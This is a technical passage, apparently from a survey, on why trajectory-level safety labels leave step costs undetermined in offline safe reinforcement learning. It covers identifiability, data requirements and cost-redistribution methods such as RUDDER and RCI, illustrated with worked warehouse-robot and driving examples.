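A hypothetical warehouse robot sometimes passes very close to a shelf (an approach) and sometimes touches it (a contact). All its other steps are known to have zero cost. The last two columns of the table show the total cost under two candidate cost functions.

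| | Approaches | Contacts | Label | Approach 0, contact 1 | Approach 0.5, contact 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| New policy | 6 | 0 | none | 0 | 3 |

Both candidates fit the two logs exactly. The row for log 2 is twice the row for log 1, so the matrix has rank 1, which is too low to determine two unknowns. Its null space consists of all multiples of (1, −2), so raising the cost of an approach by 1 and lowering the cost of a contact by 2 changes neither label. Every solution has the form (k, 1 − 2k), where k is the cost of an approach. If costs cannot be negative, k lies between 0 and 0.5, and the new policy's total cost lies between 0 and 3. With a budget of 1.5, the policy has a cost of 0 under one candidate and twice the budget under the other. More logs with two approaches per contact would not narrow this range, but one log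 with two approaches, no contact and a total cost of 0 would force k to be 0.

Software will return step costs even when the logs don't determine them. Efroni and colleagues estimate step values by least squares with a small penalty on large values. On the first two logs, as the penalty shrinks towards zero, this method gives 0.4 for an approach and 0.2 for a contact. These values fit the labels perfectly, but they make the robot's near misses look twice as bad as its collisions and give the new policy an estimated cost of 2.4. Every point on a line of solutions fits the labels equally well, and the penalty determines which one the method returns. Training a neural network also produces one of the many solutions, but it is harder to see why it produces that one.

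The ambiguity affects only some policies. If a policy's expected visit counts are d_π, its expected cost is the sum of d_π(s, a) × c(s, a), and a null-space change v matters only if it alters this sum. A policy with six approaches and three contacts has an expected cost of 3 under every solution, because its ratio of approaches to contacts is the same as in the logs. However, a safer policy usually changes this ratio, for instance by passing close to shelves without touching them.

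Real logs are further from full rank than this example, because continuous states almost never repeat exactly. The MetaDrive part of DSRL would give 9,000 equations for up to nine million unknown costs. Any method that recovers step costs from such totals must assume that similar steps have similar costs, for example by writing the cost as a weighted sum of a few features. The rank condition then applies to the totals of those features. OSIL, a method that learns from a collection of bad trajectories, is reported to recover the true costs, but it also needs such an assumption because the labels alone do not determine them.

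### Ambiguity that remains with every possible trajectory

One might hope that a complete log would remove the problem. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that it would not. They use "partially identifiable" for a reward function that infinite data narrow down to a set instead of a single answer. Even with the exact total of every possible trajectory, one can still change the rewards by potential shaping. Translated to costs, this means choosing any number Φ(s) for each state and setting

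$$c'(s,a,s')=c(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where Φ is zero in all starting and final states. Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel, so the total stays the same.

In the five-step driving log, the costs are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. If Φ is 1 in the states at steps 2, 3 and 4 and 0 elsewhere, then without discounting the costs become 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. This moves a cost of 1 from the hard braking at step 4 to the acceleration at step 1. Many people would find the new assignment more sensible, but nobody could tell from a label on the whole episode which assignment is right.

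This freedom doesn't affect whether a policy meets a budget on total cost, because every policy keeps the same expected total. It can affect methods that use step costs in other ways. At step 2 of the driving log, for example, the remaining cost is 2 under the original costs and 1 under the shifted ones. With a budget of 1, CPQ's mask would exclude the action under the original costs and keep it under the shifted ones.

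Skalse and colleagues give a general test for whether an ambiguity matters. A data source is good enough for a given purpose if any two reward functions that would produce the same data lead to the same result. By this test, potential shaping is harmless for a budget on total cost, but the first two warehouse logs fail because two cost functions that fit them lead to opposite conclusions about the new policy.

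The test also limits what one can conclude from a theorem by Gelo and colleagues. They prove that replacing the original costs with any step costs that have the same trajectory totals leaves the set of permissible policies unchanged. The proof requires equal totals on every trajectory, including those that only the new policy would produce. Their method makes the totals match by adding a correction at the last step, but it computes this correction from the episode's label, and only logged episodes have labels. Both candidate cost functions for the warehouse robot match the totals of the first two logs, yet they disagree by 3 on the new policy. Whether stop feedback contains enough information for safe offline learning, as Gelo and colleagues claim, therefore depends on which episodes the log contains.

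### Safe-or-unsafe verdicts

A verdict replaces the equation with an inequality. With a budget of 1.5 and the true costs (approach 0, contact 1), an annotator would call log 1 safe and log 2 unsafe. The third log, with two approaches and no contact, would be safe. If a is the cost of an approach and b the cost of a contact, the verdicts say only that

$$2a+b\le 1.5,\qquad 4a+2b>1.5,\qquad 2a\le 1.5 .$$

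The true costs satisfy all three conditions, but so do a = 0.5 and b = 0.2. As before, the new policy with six approaches costs 0 under the true costs and 3 under the alternative. The third log's exact total was enough to determine the costs, but its verdict is not. Even if we knew that approaches cost nothing, a contact could cost anything above 0.75 and up to 1.5.

Verdicts also don't determine the scale of the costs separately from the budget. A contact cost of 1 with a budget of 1.5 gives the same verdicts as a contact cost of 10 with a budget of 15. Setting the budget to 1.5 fixes the scale, but the estimated contact cost can still be wrong, which matters if the budget changes later. If the true cost is 1, a new budget of 6 should allow six contacts, but an estimate of 0.8 would allow seven and an estimate of 1.5 only four.

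Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study labels that depend on the step rewards through a known nonlinear rule. They point out that such a rule can make different step rewards nearly indistinguishable. In their extreme case, the label is 1 only if every step succeeds, so an episode with one failed step gets the same label as one with fifty. The number of trajectories a learner needs can then grow exponentially with the horizon.

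### What comparisons leave open

Methods that learn from comparisons usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Applied to safety, it gives the probability that a labeller judges segment σ to be safer than segment σ′:

$$\Pr[\sigma \text{ safer than } \sigma']=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\beta\,[C(\sigma')-C(\sigma)]\big)} .$$

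The parameter β describes how consistent the labeller is. With β = 1, the labeller picks the safer segment 73% of the time if the costs differ by 1 and 95% of the time if they differ by 3.

To find the null space, suppose that the labeller has judged each pair so often that the probabilities are known exactly. Taking the log-odds of the formula gives

$$\ln\frac{\Pr}{1-\Pr}=\beta\,[C(\sigma')-C(\sigma)]=\beta\,(d'-d)^{\top}c ,$$

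where d and d′ are the visit counts of the two segments. A comparison thus reveals only the difference between two totals. A change v to the step costs is invisible if it adds the same amount to both segments of every pair. When chains of comparisons connect all the segments, this means

$$\mathcal N_{\text{BT}}=\{v:\ d_i^{\top}v=m \text{ for every segment } i, \text{ for some number } m\}.$$

Setting m = 0 gives the null space for exact segment totals, so comparisons leave undetermined everything that exact totals do. If all segments have the same length H, comparisons leave exactly one further direction undetermined, which is adding a constant k to the cost of every step. This adds Hk to every segment's total and changes no comparison. Any other v with a nonzero m combines this shift with a change that leaves every segment total the same.

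For example, if a clip of two approaches and one contact has a total cost 1 higher than a clip of three approaches, then a contact has a cost 1 higher than an approach. But the costs could be 0 for an approach and 1 for a contact, or 1 and 2. A policy that makes six approaches and no contacts would have a total cost of 0 in the first case and 6 in the second.

If every episode has the same length, one episode with a known total is enough to remove the shift. If lengths vary, the shift changes which policies look best. With k = 0.1, a careful route of 100 steps gains 10 units of cost, while a hasty one of 50 steps gains 5. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes the same problem for rewards, where adding a constant often changes the optimal policies but never the preference between two segments. It reports that this problem had a dramatic effect in experiments.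 To compensate, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) added 50 artificially labelled pairs to each dataset.

Comparing segments of different lengths would help in principle. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between all possible segments, including between a single step and an empty segment, determine the reward of every possible step. The proof assumes infinite data and a labeller who follows the model exactly. It is also unclear how a person would judge whether one second of driving is safer than no driving.

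The size of the costs is a separate difficulty, because under the formula it can be inferred only from the labeller's mistakes. If the labeller always picks the safer segment, the comparisons show the order of the segments' costs but not their magnitudes. Skalse and colleagues note that noisy comparisons of this kind are therefore more informative than perfect ones. Suppose a labeller has only ranked single events and always ranks an approach as safer than a contact. If a contact costs 1, an approach could cost 0.3 or 0.7. A manoeuvre with a 50% chance of contact has an expected cost of 0.5, so it is worse than a guaranteed approach if an approach costs 0.3 and better if it costs 0.7. Even with a noisy labeller, one needs to know β to turn the log-odds into costs.

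*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) restates a result by Skalse and colleagues that comparisons of complete trajectories determine each trajectory's total reward up to an added constant, which is the same for all trajectories. This constant does not affect how policies rank by reward, but when the labels are about cost, it can change whether a policy is within the budget.

### Why logs make the problem worse

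Habits in the behaviour policy can create null directions that the task does not require. Suppose the warehouse robot sounds its horn at every contact and at no other time. The columns for "horn" and "contact" in D are identical, so assigning the whole cost to the horn fits the labels equally well. A policy trained on that solution could learn to hit shelves without sounding the horn. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of mistake reward confusion and gives an example from the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right during training and agents can mistake running right for the goal.

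Testing on held-out episodes from the same log will not reveal the mistake, because the horn sounds at every contact in those episodes too. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes learned rewards that rely on such correlations. These rewards reach near-perfect accuracy on held-out comparisons but produce poor behaviour when a policy is trained to maximise them. Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that their method also finds statistical rather than causal associations, so it identifies risky situations rather than the actions that cause the harm.

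A near-perfect correlation is almost as bad as a perfect one. Suppose one log contains 20 approaches and 10 contacts and another contains 21 approaches and 10 contacts, both with a true total of 10. The rank is 2, and the solution is correct, with 0 for an approach and 1 for a contact. But if the annotator miscounts the second total as 11, the solution becomes 1 for an approach and −1 for a contact.

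If costs cannot be negative and the labels are exact, every step in an episode with a total cost of 0 must also cost 0. When violations are rare, safe episodes therefore determine the costs of many steps, and the uncertainty is concentrated on the steps that occur only in violating episodes. Suppose that 3 out of 1,000 episodes contain a violation and that these three include 60 kinds of step that no safe episode contains. The labels then give three equations for sixty unknowns, which are the costs of the steps that matter most. If the labels are only safe-or-unsafe verdicts and the budget is positive, even a safe episode can include steps with positive costs. A kind of step that appears in no episode has a column of zeros, so the labels give no information about its cost.

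The logs may also omit part of the state. If approaches are dangerous only on a wet floor and the robot does not record wetness, no single cost for "approach" fits all the logs. Least squares then gives an average that depends on how often the floor was wet when the data were collected. A policy used mainly on wet days will have a higher cost than predicted.

Sometimes it is the labeller who cannot see everything. Lang and colleagues describe the labeller's beliefs with a matrix B, which gives the probability of each true trajectory for each possible recording, and assume that the labeller judges the expected total under those beliefs. A second matrix, Γ, turns a reward for each state into a total for each trajectory. Even if B is known, comparisons leave the totals open up to a constant and any element of

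$$\ker B\cap \operatorname{im}\Gamma ,$$

which contains the changes that come from some set of state rewards (im Γ) and that average out to zero under the labeller's beliefs (ker B).

A front-facing dashcam cannot show whether a cyclist is beside the car. If the labeller thinks there is a 10% chance of one, the clip has a perceived cost of 0.9x + 0.1y, where x is the cost without a cyclist and y is the cost with one. The sensible values x = 0 and y = 1 give 0.1, but x = 0.11 and y = 0 also give about 0.1, and they assign no cost to squeezing past a cyclist. Other recordings may rule out the second solution. Lang and colleagues give one example where they remove the ambiguity and another where they do not. In four small tests with a simulated labeller, accounting for the labeller's limited view led to the best policy in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck,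 because their theory predicted that the ambiguity would remain.

A learner that can still act can run the experiment that would resolve the ambiguity. One of the algorithms that Efroni and colleagues propose for this chooses the policy with the highest estimated reward plus a bonus proportional to

$$\sqrt{d_\pi^{\top}(D^{\top}D+\lambda I)^{-1}d_\pi},$$

which is large for combinations of steps that past episodes barely constrain. For the first two warehouse logs and λ = 1, this term is 2.9 for six approaches without contact and 1.3 for six approaches with three contacts. The bonus would encourage the robot to try close approaches without contact, which is exactly the missing third log. With a fixed log, the term can only serve as a warning.

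If annotators are still available, they can label segments of an existing log, which requires no new driving. Suppose both approaches in log 1 came before the contact. Cutting the recording just before the contact gives a clip with two approaches and no contact. If annotators give this clip an exact cost of 0, that label determines both costs. Segment labels can therefore raise the rank of D without changing the log, but they cannot separate the contact from the horn, because the two always occur in the same step.

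### Agreement between training runs

If trajectory labels do not determine step costs, repeated training on the same labels should produce different values. Haroon and Fleming tested this on nine DSRL tasks. For each task, they trained state values on 1,000 pairs of clips, repeated the training with three random seeds, and used the values from each run to score the same 5,000 transitions. The overall rankings were similar, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.99 between runs, but the top 1% of transitions were much less stable. The overlap between two runs' top 1% lists, calculated as the number of transitions in both lists divided by the number in either, ranged from 0.39 to 0.92. Each list had 50 transitions, so two runs shared between 28 and 48 of them.

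The learned values put 79.8% to 100% of held-out trajectory pairs in the right order. Haroon and Fleming conclude that the values are reliable for ranking trajectories but not single transitions. However, the single-transition result measures agreement between runs, while the trajectory result measures accuracy against the true costs. The held-out pairs also came from the lowest and highest quarters of the cost range, which makes them easier to order than typical pairs.

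The control experiment weakens the case further. Haroon and Fleming trained the same kind of network with a cost label on every step and repeated the comparison. These networks agreed less, though they should have agreed more if missing step labels were the reason for the disagreement. Their correlations were 0.43 to 0.82 and their top-1% overlap was 0.31 to 0.67, compared with 0.42 to 0.90, depending on the task, for the networks trained on comparisons. Disagreement between runs is therefore not evidence that the null space caused it. The control is imperfect because its networks learned to predict future cost, which is harder than predicting the cost of the current step. But it leaves the null-space argument resting on algebra. Haroon and Fleming more or less accept this when they say that values for single transitions are unreliable under both kinds of label.

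The comparisons' coverage is better evidence. The 1,000 pairs included only 1.4% to 4.2% of the states in each dataset, and a typical state among these appeared in about one clip. Most of these states therefore had no second equation to separate them from their neighbours in the clip. Roughly 97% of all states had no equation, so their values came entirely from the network's generalisation.

Even if the runs had agreed, the values could still have been wrong. For the warehouse robot, the penalised least-squares method gives the same wrong answer, 0.4 and 0.2, every time. In Haroon and Fleming's tests, the runs agreed most closely on a swimming-robot task, where the values also ordered 99.6% of held-out pairs correctly. Yet the policy trained on the episodes selected by their full procedure had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. On the task where the runs agreed least, the policy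 stayed within its budget.

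## How much data trajectory labels require

A learner can choose a good policy without knowing the step costs if it can predict the total cost of each policy it considers, as it can for a warehouse policy with two approaches per contact. For other policies, the number of labelled episodes it needs depends on how far they depart from the logged behaviour. Most of the theory on this concerns rewards, but much of it also applies to costs.

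### Coverage of steps and of trajectories

The usual measure of coverage is concentrability, the largest ratio between how often a policy takes a step and how often the behaviour policy μ takes it:

$$C(\pi)=\max_{t,s,a}\frac{d_t^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_t^{\mu}(s,a)} .$$

Here d_t^π(s, a) is the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step t. The weights in COptiDICE are ratios of the same kind. If a policy always brakes in a state where the logged driver brakes one time in ten, and both reach that state equally often, the ratio is 10. If the driver never brakes there, the ratio is infinite.

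The same ratio for whole trajectories grows much faster. Suppose the driver picks one of two actions at random at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first. Each step has a ratio of 2, but the driver produces the new policy's full sequence only once in 2²⁰ episodes on average, so the trajectory ratio is 1,048,576. Trajectory labels seem to require coverage of whole trajectories, which would take an impractical amount of data for long episodes.

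### Why coverage of steps can be enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that for sums it does not. Their method uses half the log to fit step rewards whose sums match the labels by least squares. It then writes the fitted rewards into the other half and runs an ordinary offline algorithm on it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted rewards satisfy, for every policy π,

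$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\ \lesssim\ T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}} .$$

J(π) is the policy's true expected total, and Ĵ(π) is its expected total under the fitted rewards. The number of labelled trajectories is n, and |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions. The symbol ≲ means that the inequality holds up to a constant factor, and totals lie between 0 and 1. The bound does not include the trajectory ratio, and it can hold even if the fitted rewards are wrong about individual steps.

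The difficulty is that errors can cancel within a logged trajectory, for example +1 early on and −1 later. A new policy might join the early part to a different ending, where nothing cancels. The Markov property prevents this. Since the future depends only on the current state, the log combines each way of reaching a state s with each way of continuing from it. If the totals are right for all these combinations, every route to s must have built up the same error, Φ(s), and every continuation must have the error −Φ(s). A step from s to s′ then has the error Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This is potential shaping, which cancels along any trajectory made of logged steps. Jia and colleagues prove a version for approximate totals. If f(τ) is the error in a trajectory's predicted total, then up to constants and logarithms

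$$\mathbb E_\pi[f(\tau)^2]\ \lesssim\ T^3\,C(\pi)\ \mathbb E_\mu[f(\tau)^2] .$$

The result is consistent with the ambiguity in the warehouse logs. If every logged episode has two approaches per contact, a policy with approaches and no contacts must take some step that is not in the logs. Its concentrability is therefore infinite, and the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

### OPAC and the price of one label per episode

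Fixing the rewards before choosing a policy means the guarantee needs data covering every policy that the offline algorithm might return. Otherwise, a policy could look good only because the fitted rewards are too high on steps that the log rarely contains. Jia and colleagues, like Ren and Xie, avoid this problem through pessimism, which means judging each policy by an unfavourable reward function that still fits the data.

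The algorithm by Ren and Xie, outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic (OPAC), works in rounds. For the current policy π, it looks for the critic f and the step rewards r that minimise

$$A(\pi,f)+\eta\,B(\pi,r,f)+\eta\,E(r) .$$

A is the critic's estimate of how much π improves on the logged actions, so minimising it gives a pessimistic estimate of the policy. B measures how inconsistent the critic is with the rewards r, and E is the average squared gap between the labels and the sums of those rewards. The weight η discourages pessimistic estimates that contradict the log. OPAC then makes actions with high critic values more likely and starts the next round. After the last round, it picks one policy at random from all the rounds and uses it for the whole episode.

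The theorem assumes step rewards between 0 and 1, and labels between 0 and T that equal the true total on average but may be noisy. The true reward function has to be among the candidates. The critics also have to be able to represent the values of each policy, and the result of a critic update under any candidate reward function. With enough rounds and no representation error, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

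$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\tilde O\!\left(T^2\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)}{n}}\right) .$$

The left side is the shortfall in expected total reward compared with π*, the best policy in the class. Only the coverage of π* matters. The symbol Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, including the size of the model classes. Solving for n shows that reaching a shortfall of ε takes about T⁴C(π*)/ε² trajectories.

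If the horizon doubles and the acceptable error ε stays fixed, n must therefore grow by a factor of 2⁴ = 16. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 with the same ε requires 10,000 times as many episodes. If the horizon and ε both double, so that ε remains the same fraction of the largest possible total, n grows by a factor of 4.

Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. Their hard case is a chain of T steps with two actions at each step, one slightly better than the other. Both actions appear equally often in the log, so concentrability is at most 2, and the learner has nothing to learn about transitions. The label is either 0 or T, drawn at random so that its average equals the true total. Any learner then has a shortfall of order T²/√n on some version of the chain.

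For labels on every step, the known lower bound is of order T³/ε² trajectories, so Ren and Xie conclude that trajectory labels require more data by a factor of T. This compares the worst cases of two different problems. On the chain itself, a learner with noisy 0-or-1 labels for each step could compare the two actions at each step separately, and about T²/ε² trajectories would be enough, so the factor there is T². If the trajectory labels were exact totals, T + 1 trajectories with suitably varied actions would determine the better action at every step, which is 101 trajectories for a chain of 100 steps. Much of the data requirement therefore comes from using a trajectory label that is right on average but can be wrong by almost T.

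Jia and colleagues describe trajectory labels as statistically no harder than step labels "up to polynomial factors in horizon". This rules out a penalty that grows exponentially with the horizon T, but even a single factor of T means 1,000 times as many episodes when each episode has 1,000 steps. The two papers' mathematical results are consistent, but Ren and Xie's is more informative for anyone with a fixed labelling budget.

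The earlier theory by Efroni and colleagues covers a learner that collects its own episodes in a world with S states and A actions. When the transitions are known, their best algorithm has an average shortfall of about SAT/√K after K episodes, ignoring logarithms. Doubling the horizon T at a fixed shortfall therefore takes four times as many episodes instead of 16. One reason is that their label is less noisy, since a sum of independent step rewards typically strays from its mean by about √T. But the bound is useless for continuous states, where S is infinite, and the algorithm that achieves it is computationally intractable. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives guarantees for large state spaces, and proves that a learner collecting its own data can need exponentially more episodes with trajectory labels than with step labels. The offline results avoid this exponential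 gap by assuming that the log already covers the good policy.

### Comparisons

OPAC needs only one change to learn from comparisons of whole trajectories. It fits the rewards with the Bradley–Terry model instead of least squares. The leading part of the error keeps its form, T²√(C(π*)/n), but Ren and Xie multiply it by √(1 + 1/α), where

$$\alpha=\frac{\beta^2}{2}\min_{|w|\le T}\frac{e^{\beta w}}{(1+e^{\beta w})^2}$$

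and β is the labeller's consistency. They treat this factor as a constant of the comparison model, but it depends on the horizon. With β = 1 it raises the number of trajectories in the bound about 44,000 times for T = 10 and 970 million times for T = 20. If two totals differ by 10, the labeller chooses the better trajectory 99.995% of the time, so the labels barely distinguish a difference of 10 from one of 9. Jia and colleagues have a similar exponential factor and regard it as inherent in the Bradley–Terry model. It is a worst case, however, and a log in which most trajectories have similar totals would need far fewer comparisons.

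Comparisons also don't determine the overall level of cost, which is needed to check a policy against a safety budget. Ren and Xie's proof suggests a remedy, since it bounds the error in the estimated difference between a policy's expected total cost and the average total in the log. If comparisons put the policy's expected total 8 below the log's average, and a sample of exact totals puts that average at 25, the estimate for the policy is 17. The sample only has to be large enough to estimate the log's average.

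### Verdicts and other nonlinear labels

The results above need a label whose expected value is a sum over steps. Ren and Xie also study nonlinear labels, where the learner's goal is to maximise the expected label. They show that the data required can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, T. Their example uses a label that is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Each step has one right action, and the logged actions are chosen at random from two options, so concentrability is only 2, but just one episode in 2ᵀ has the label 1. The best policy scores 1. With at most 2ᵀ⁻² trajectories (262,144 for T = 20), every learner scores at least 1/8 less than that on average in some version of the problem.

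They then identify rules for which learning is feasible. One of their two coefficients compares how much two candidate reward functions differ step by step with how much their labels R differ:

$$\rho=\sup_{r\ne r'}\frac{\sum_t \mathbb E_\mu[(r_t-r'_t)^2]}{\mathbb E_\mu[(R(\tau;r)-R(\tau;r'))^2]} .$$

The other measures how much the same differences shrink in the critic's updates. If both are moderate and the rule meets certain conditions, the required data grow only polynomially. For an ordinary sum, ρ is infinite whenever two candidates differ only by a null-space change, but the theorem for sums does not use ρ because, unlike the proof for nonlinear labels, it does not need to recover the step rewards.

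A central condition is that the label can be computed backwards from the last step, with the result at each step being a linear function of the value of the following steps, plus a constant. The verdict "total within budget" fails this condition. With a budget of 1, if the first step has cost 0, continuations with total costs of 0 and 1 both stay within the budget and one with a total cost of 2 does not, so the recursion must give the first two the same value. If the first step has cost 1, only the continuation with cost 0 stays within the budget, so those two need different values. Adding the remaining budget to the state would repair the recursion, but calculating that budget requires the missing step costs.

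The sum theorem also does not cover yes-or-no verdicts when the goal is still a low average cost, because the average of such a verdict is not the episode's total cost. The theorem would apply if annotators called an episode unsafe with a probability proportional to its cost, but that would be an unusual way to judge a drive.

A budget of zero is an exception because, if each step either violates a rule or does not, "no step violated" is the all-or-nothing label above, which has the required recursive form. The exponential example is a misleading guide to most safety logs, though, because almost every episode in it is a failure. When 97% of episodes are safe, each safe verdict shows that every step in its episode was safe, and a policy can keep to those steps. The amount of data needed depends on how often each verdict appears in the log. Suppose that one of two actions is chosen at random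 at each of 20 steps, and that the wrong one has a cost of 1. About one episode in a million is safe with a budget of 0, about one in 5,000 with a budget of 2, and 59% with a budget of 10.

Two other labels from Ren and Xie's list resemble safety labels. The first scores an episode by its best single step, so a safety version would give only the cost of the worst step. This label does not meet their conditions, and it can carry no information about the other steps. For example, if the last step always has the highest cost and that cost never varies, the label is the same for every episode. The second label adds up rewards until the first one that is zero or negative and ignores the rest, much as a monitor ends an episode. Two good steps followed by a catastrophe can then have the same score as ten mediocre steps. Stop feedback avoids this problem because the log records where the episode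 ended.

### Testing the assumptions on safety data

For costs that do add up, the bound by Jia and colleagues applies unchanged, since the algebra is the same for costs and rewards. It covers the average cost, which a standard CMDP limits. Their inequality for squared errors also limits how often single episodes can have large errors, though it doesn't give a guarantee for every episode. If the root-mean-square error in a policy's predicted totals is 2, at most 4% of its episodes can be off by 10 or more.

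The OPAC theorem is about maximising one total, without a budget. One way to add a budget is to accept a policy only if its cost stays within the budget under every cost function that fits the labels. If the true cost function is among them, every accepted policy is safe. A safe policy with good coverage will also pass if its true cost is far enough below the budget to allow for error. With a budget of 20 and an error of up to 5, a policy with a true cost of 15 always passes. With the first two warehouse logs and a budget of 1.5, the robot would have to reject the policy with six approaches, because one of the solutions gives that policy a cost of 3. Safety budgets often stay fixed as episodes get longer, so the factor of 16 is the relevant increase in data when the horizon doubles.

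The theory requires the log to cover the safe policy but not accidents, so the rarity of violations is less of a problem than it seems. Suppose that 3 episodes in 1,000 contain a particular violating step. A cost function that ignores this step gets 99.7% of the labels right, and a policy that takes it in every episode has a concentrability of at least 333. Evaluating such a policy accurately takes hundreds of times as much data, but a pessimistic learner can reject it without an accurate estimate. The log does need to include safe responses to dangerous situations. If drivers brake in time in only one of 100 such situations, a policy that always brakes in time has a concentrability of about 100.

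Two assumptions are harder to meet. The theorem for OPAC allows small errors in the critics, but it requires the set of candidate reward functions to contain a correct one. If the robot does not record whether the floor is wet, no candidate is correct, and more data will not help. Putting the whole history into the state would make costs additive even for the valves that must open in order, but the data would then lack coverage. Jia and colleagues point out that in language models, where the state is all the text so far, step coverage becomes trajectory coverage. Adding only the position of valve A to the state avoids this problem.

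The proofs also assume that one behaviour policy, which depends only on the current state, produced the whole log. Suppose a warehouse robot delivers to shelf P and then to shelf Q, returning to the same bay in between. One operator always uses the wide aisles, with a total cost of 0, and another always uses the narrow ones, with a total cost of 2. In the pooled log, a policy that goes wide to P and narrow to Q has a concentrability of only 2. But its cost could be anything from 0 to 2, because the trajectory labels do not show how the cost is divided between the two narrow aisles, and more episodes from these operators would not help. The cancellation argument requires episodes that combine one operator's first delivery with the other's second, and the log contains none. Stitching relies on exactly these new combinations. If every step had a cost label, the same log would be enough to determine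 the policy's cost. DSRL also pools trajectories from many policies, so a low step ratio there would not by itself guarantee that trajectory labels are enough.

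## Methods that spread a trajectory's label over its steps

Algorithms that need a cost for each step cannot train directly on data with one label per episode, so several methods first convert each label into step costs. This requires estimating how much each step contributed to a later outcome, a problem known as temporal credit assignment. Many different sets of step costs usually fit the same labels, so each method also needs a rule for choosing among them.

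The simplest rule divides the label equally among the steps. If a monitor halts a four-step drive and the label is 1, each step gets 0.25. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) lists this rule among the existing methods for rewards, along with the least-squares fit described earlier and a compromise between the two, which fits the label using a random part of each trajectory. Even with equal shares, a step that occurs mostly in halted drives gets a higher average over many episodes than one that occurs mostly in safe drives. But the average cannot distinguish a dangerous step from a harmless one that usually comes just before it.

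### Crediting changes in a prediction

A more selective rule credits only the steps that change the predicted outcome. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) developed this rule for delayed rewards. The method trains a network to predict an episode's total reward after every step, and credits each step with the change in the prediction. If the predicted chance of a stop rises from 0.2 to 0.7 when the driver accelerates, the acceleration receives a credit of 0.5.

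The aim is to remove the delay. A critic that learns by bootstrapping passes a late reward back through the episode gradually, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates it needs can grow exponentially with the delay. Averaging the totals of complete episodes avoids this problem, but the averages are noisy because they include everything else that happens later. Let q(s, a) be the expected total after action a in state s under the current policy. The ideal redistributed reward for step t is then, on average,

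$$\tilde r_t = q(s_t,a_t)-q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

With these rewards, the expected sum of later rewards is zero, so the learner can compare the actions in a state by each action's average immediate reward.

The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. A network without memory would predict from each state separately, with a new error each time, and every change in the error would look like a credit. An LSTM's consecutive errors tend to be similar, so they largely cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next. If a late state reveals the outcome, the network can rely on that state and ignore the earlier action that caused it, a problem called explaining away. To discourage this, Arjona-Medina and colleagues give the network the differences between consecutive steps.

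In a grid world where the agent had to defuse a bomb for a reward at the end, RUDDER learned faster than all the alternatives, and its lead seemed to grow exponentially with the reward's delay. On 52 Atari video games, RUDDER learned faster than the same algorithm without redistribution in 32 and finished with a higher score in 29. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that redistribution can introduce spurious rewards. New episodes can expose these errors while an agent is still playing, but a fixed log provides none.

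### From a stop label to step costs

Redistribution-based Cost Inference (RCI), the method that Gelo and colleagues published in August 2026, applies this idea to safety costs in a fixed log. It has five stages:

1. An expert or automatic monitor marks the first unsafe step in each episode. The recording ends there and the episode gets a total cost of 1. An episode without an unsafe step gets 0.
2. An LSTM learns to predict this total from the states and actions so far.
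3. Each step receives the change in the prediction as its cost.
4. The last step also receives the gap between the label and the final prediction.
5. A constrained offline algorithm, here the combination of BCQ and a Lagrange multiplier, learns from the completed cost column.

Write Ĉ(τ₁:ₜ) for the prediction after t steps, with a prediction of 0 before the first step. The cost of step t is

$$\tilde c_t=\hat C(\tau_{1:t})-\hat C(\tau_{1:t-1})+\delta_t ,\qquad \delta_T=C(\tau)-\hat C(\tau_{1:T}),$$

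and the correction δ is zero at every step before the last. Suppose a monitor halts a drive at its fourth step, and the network's predictions are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9.

| Step | Prediction after the step | Change | Correction | Step cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The costs sum to 1, as the label requires. The stop label alone would put the whole cost on step 4, whereas RCI puts half of it on step 3, before any unsafe event occurred. If the driver had braked in time and the episode had ended safely at step 4, the first three costs would be the same and the fourth would be −0.7. RCI can therefore produce negative costs, which methods that track a remaining budget usually exclude.

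The loss printed in Gelo and colleagues' paper applies only to the prediction for the complete episode, while RUDDER trains the prediction at every step. In a halted highway episode, the last state always shows another car too close. A network trained only on complete episodes could learn to rely on that state alone, predicting 0 until then and reproducing the original stop label. The printed loss does not rule this out, but it apparently did not happen, since the redistributed costs in their sample episodes rise before the stop.

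### Does redistribution lose anything?

Gelo and colleagues call the transformation "lossless in theory". Their theorem is that every policy keeps its expected total cost, so the best policy and its Lagrange multiplier also stay the same. They prove it by adding up the step costs of a trajectory. Each prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the label remains.

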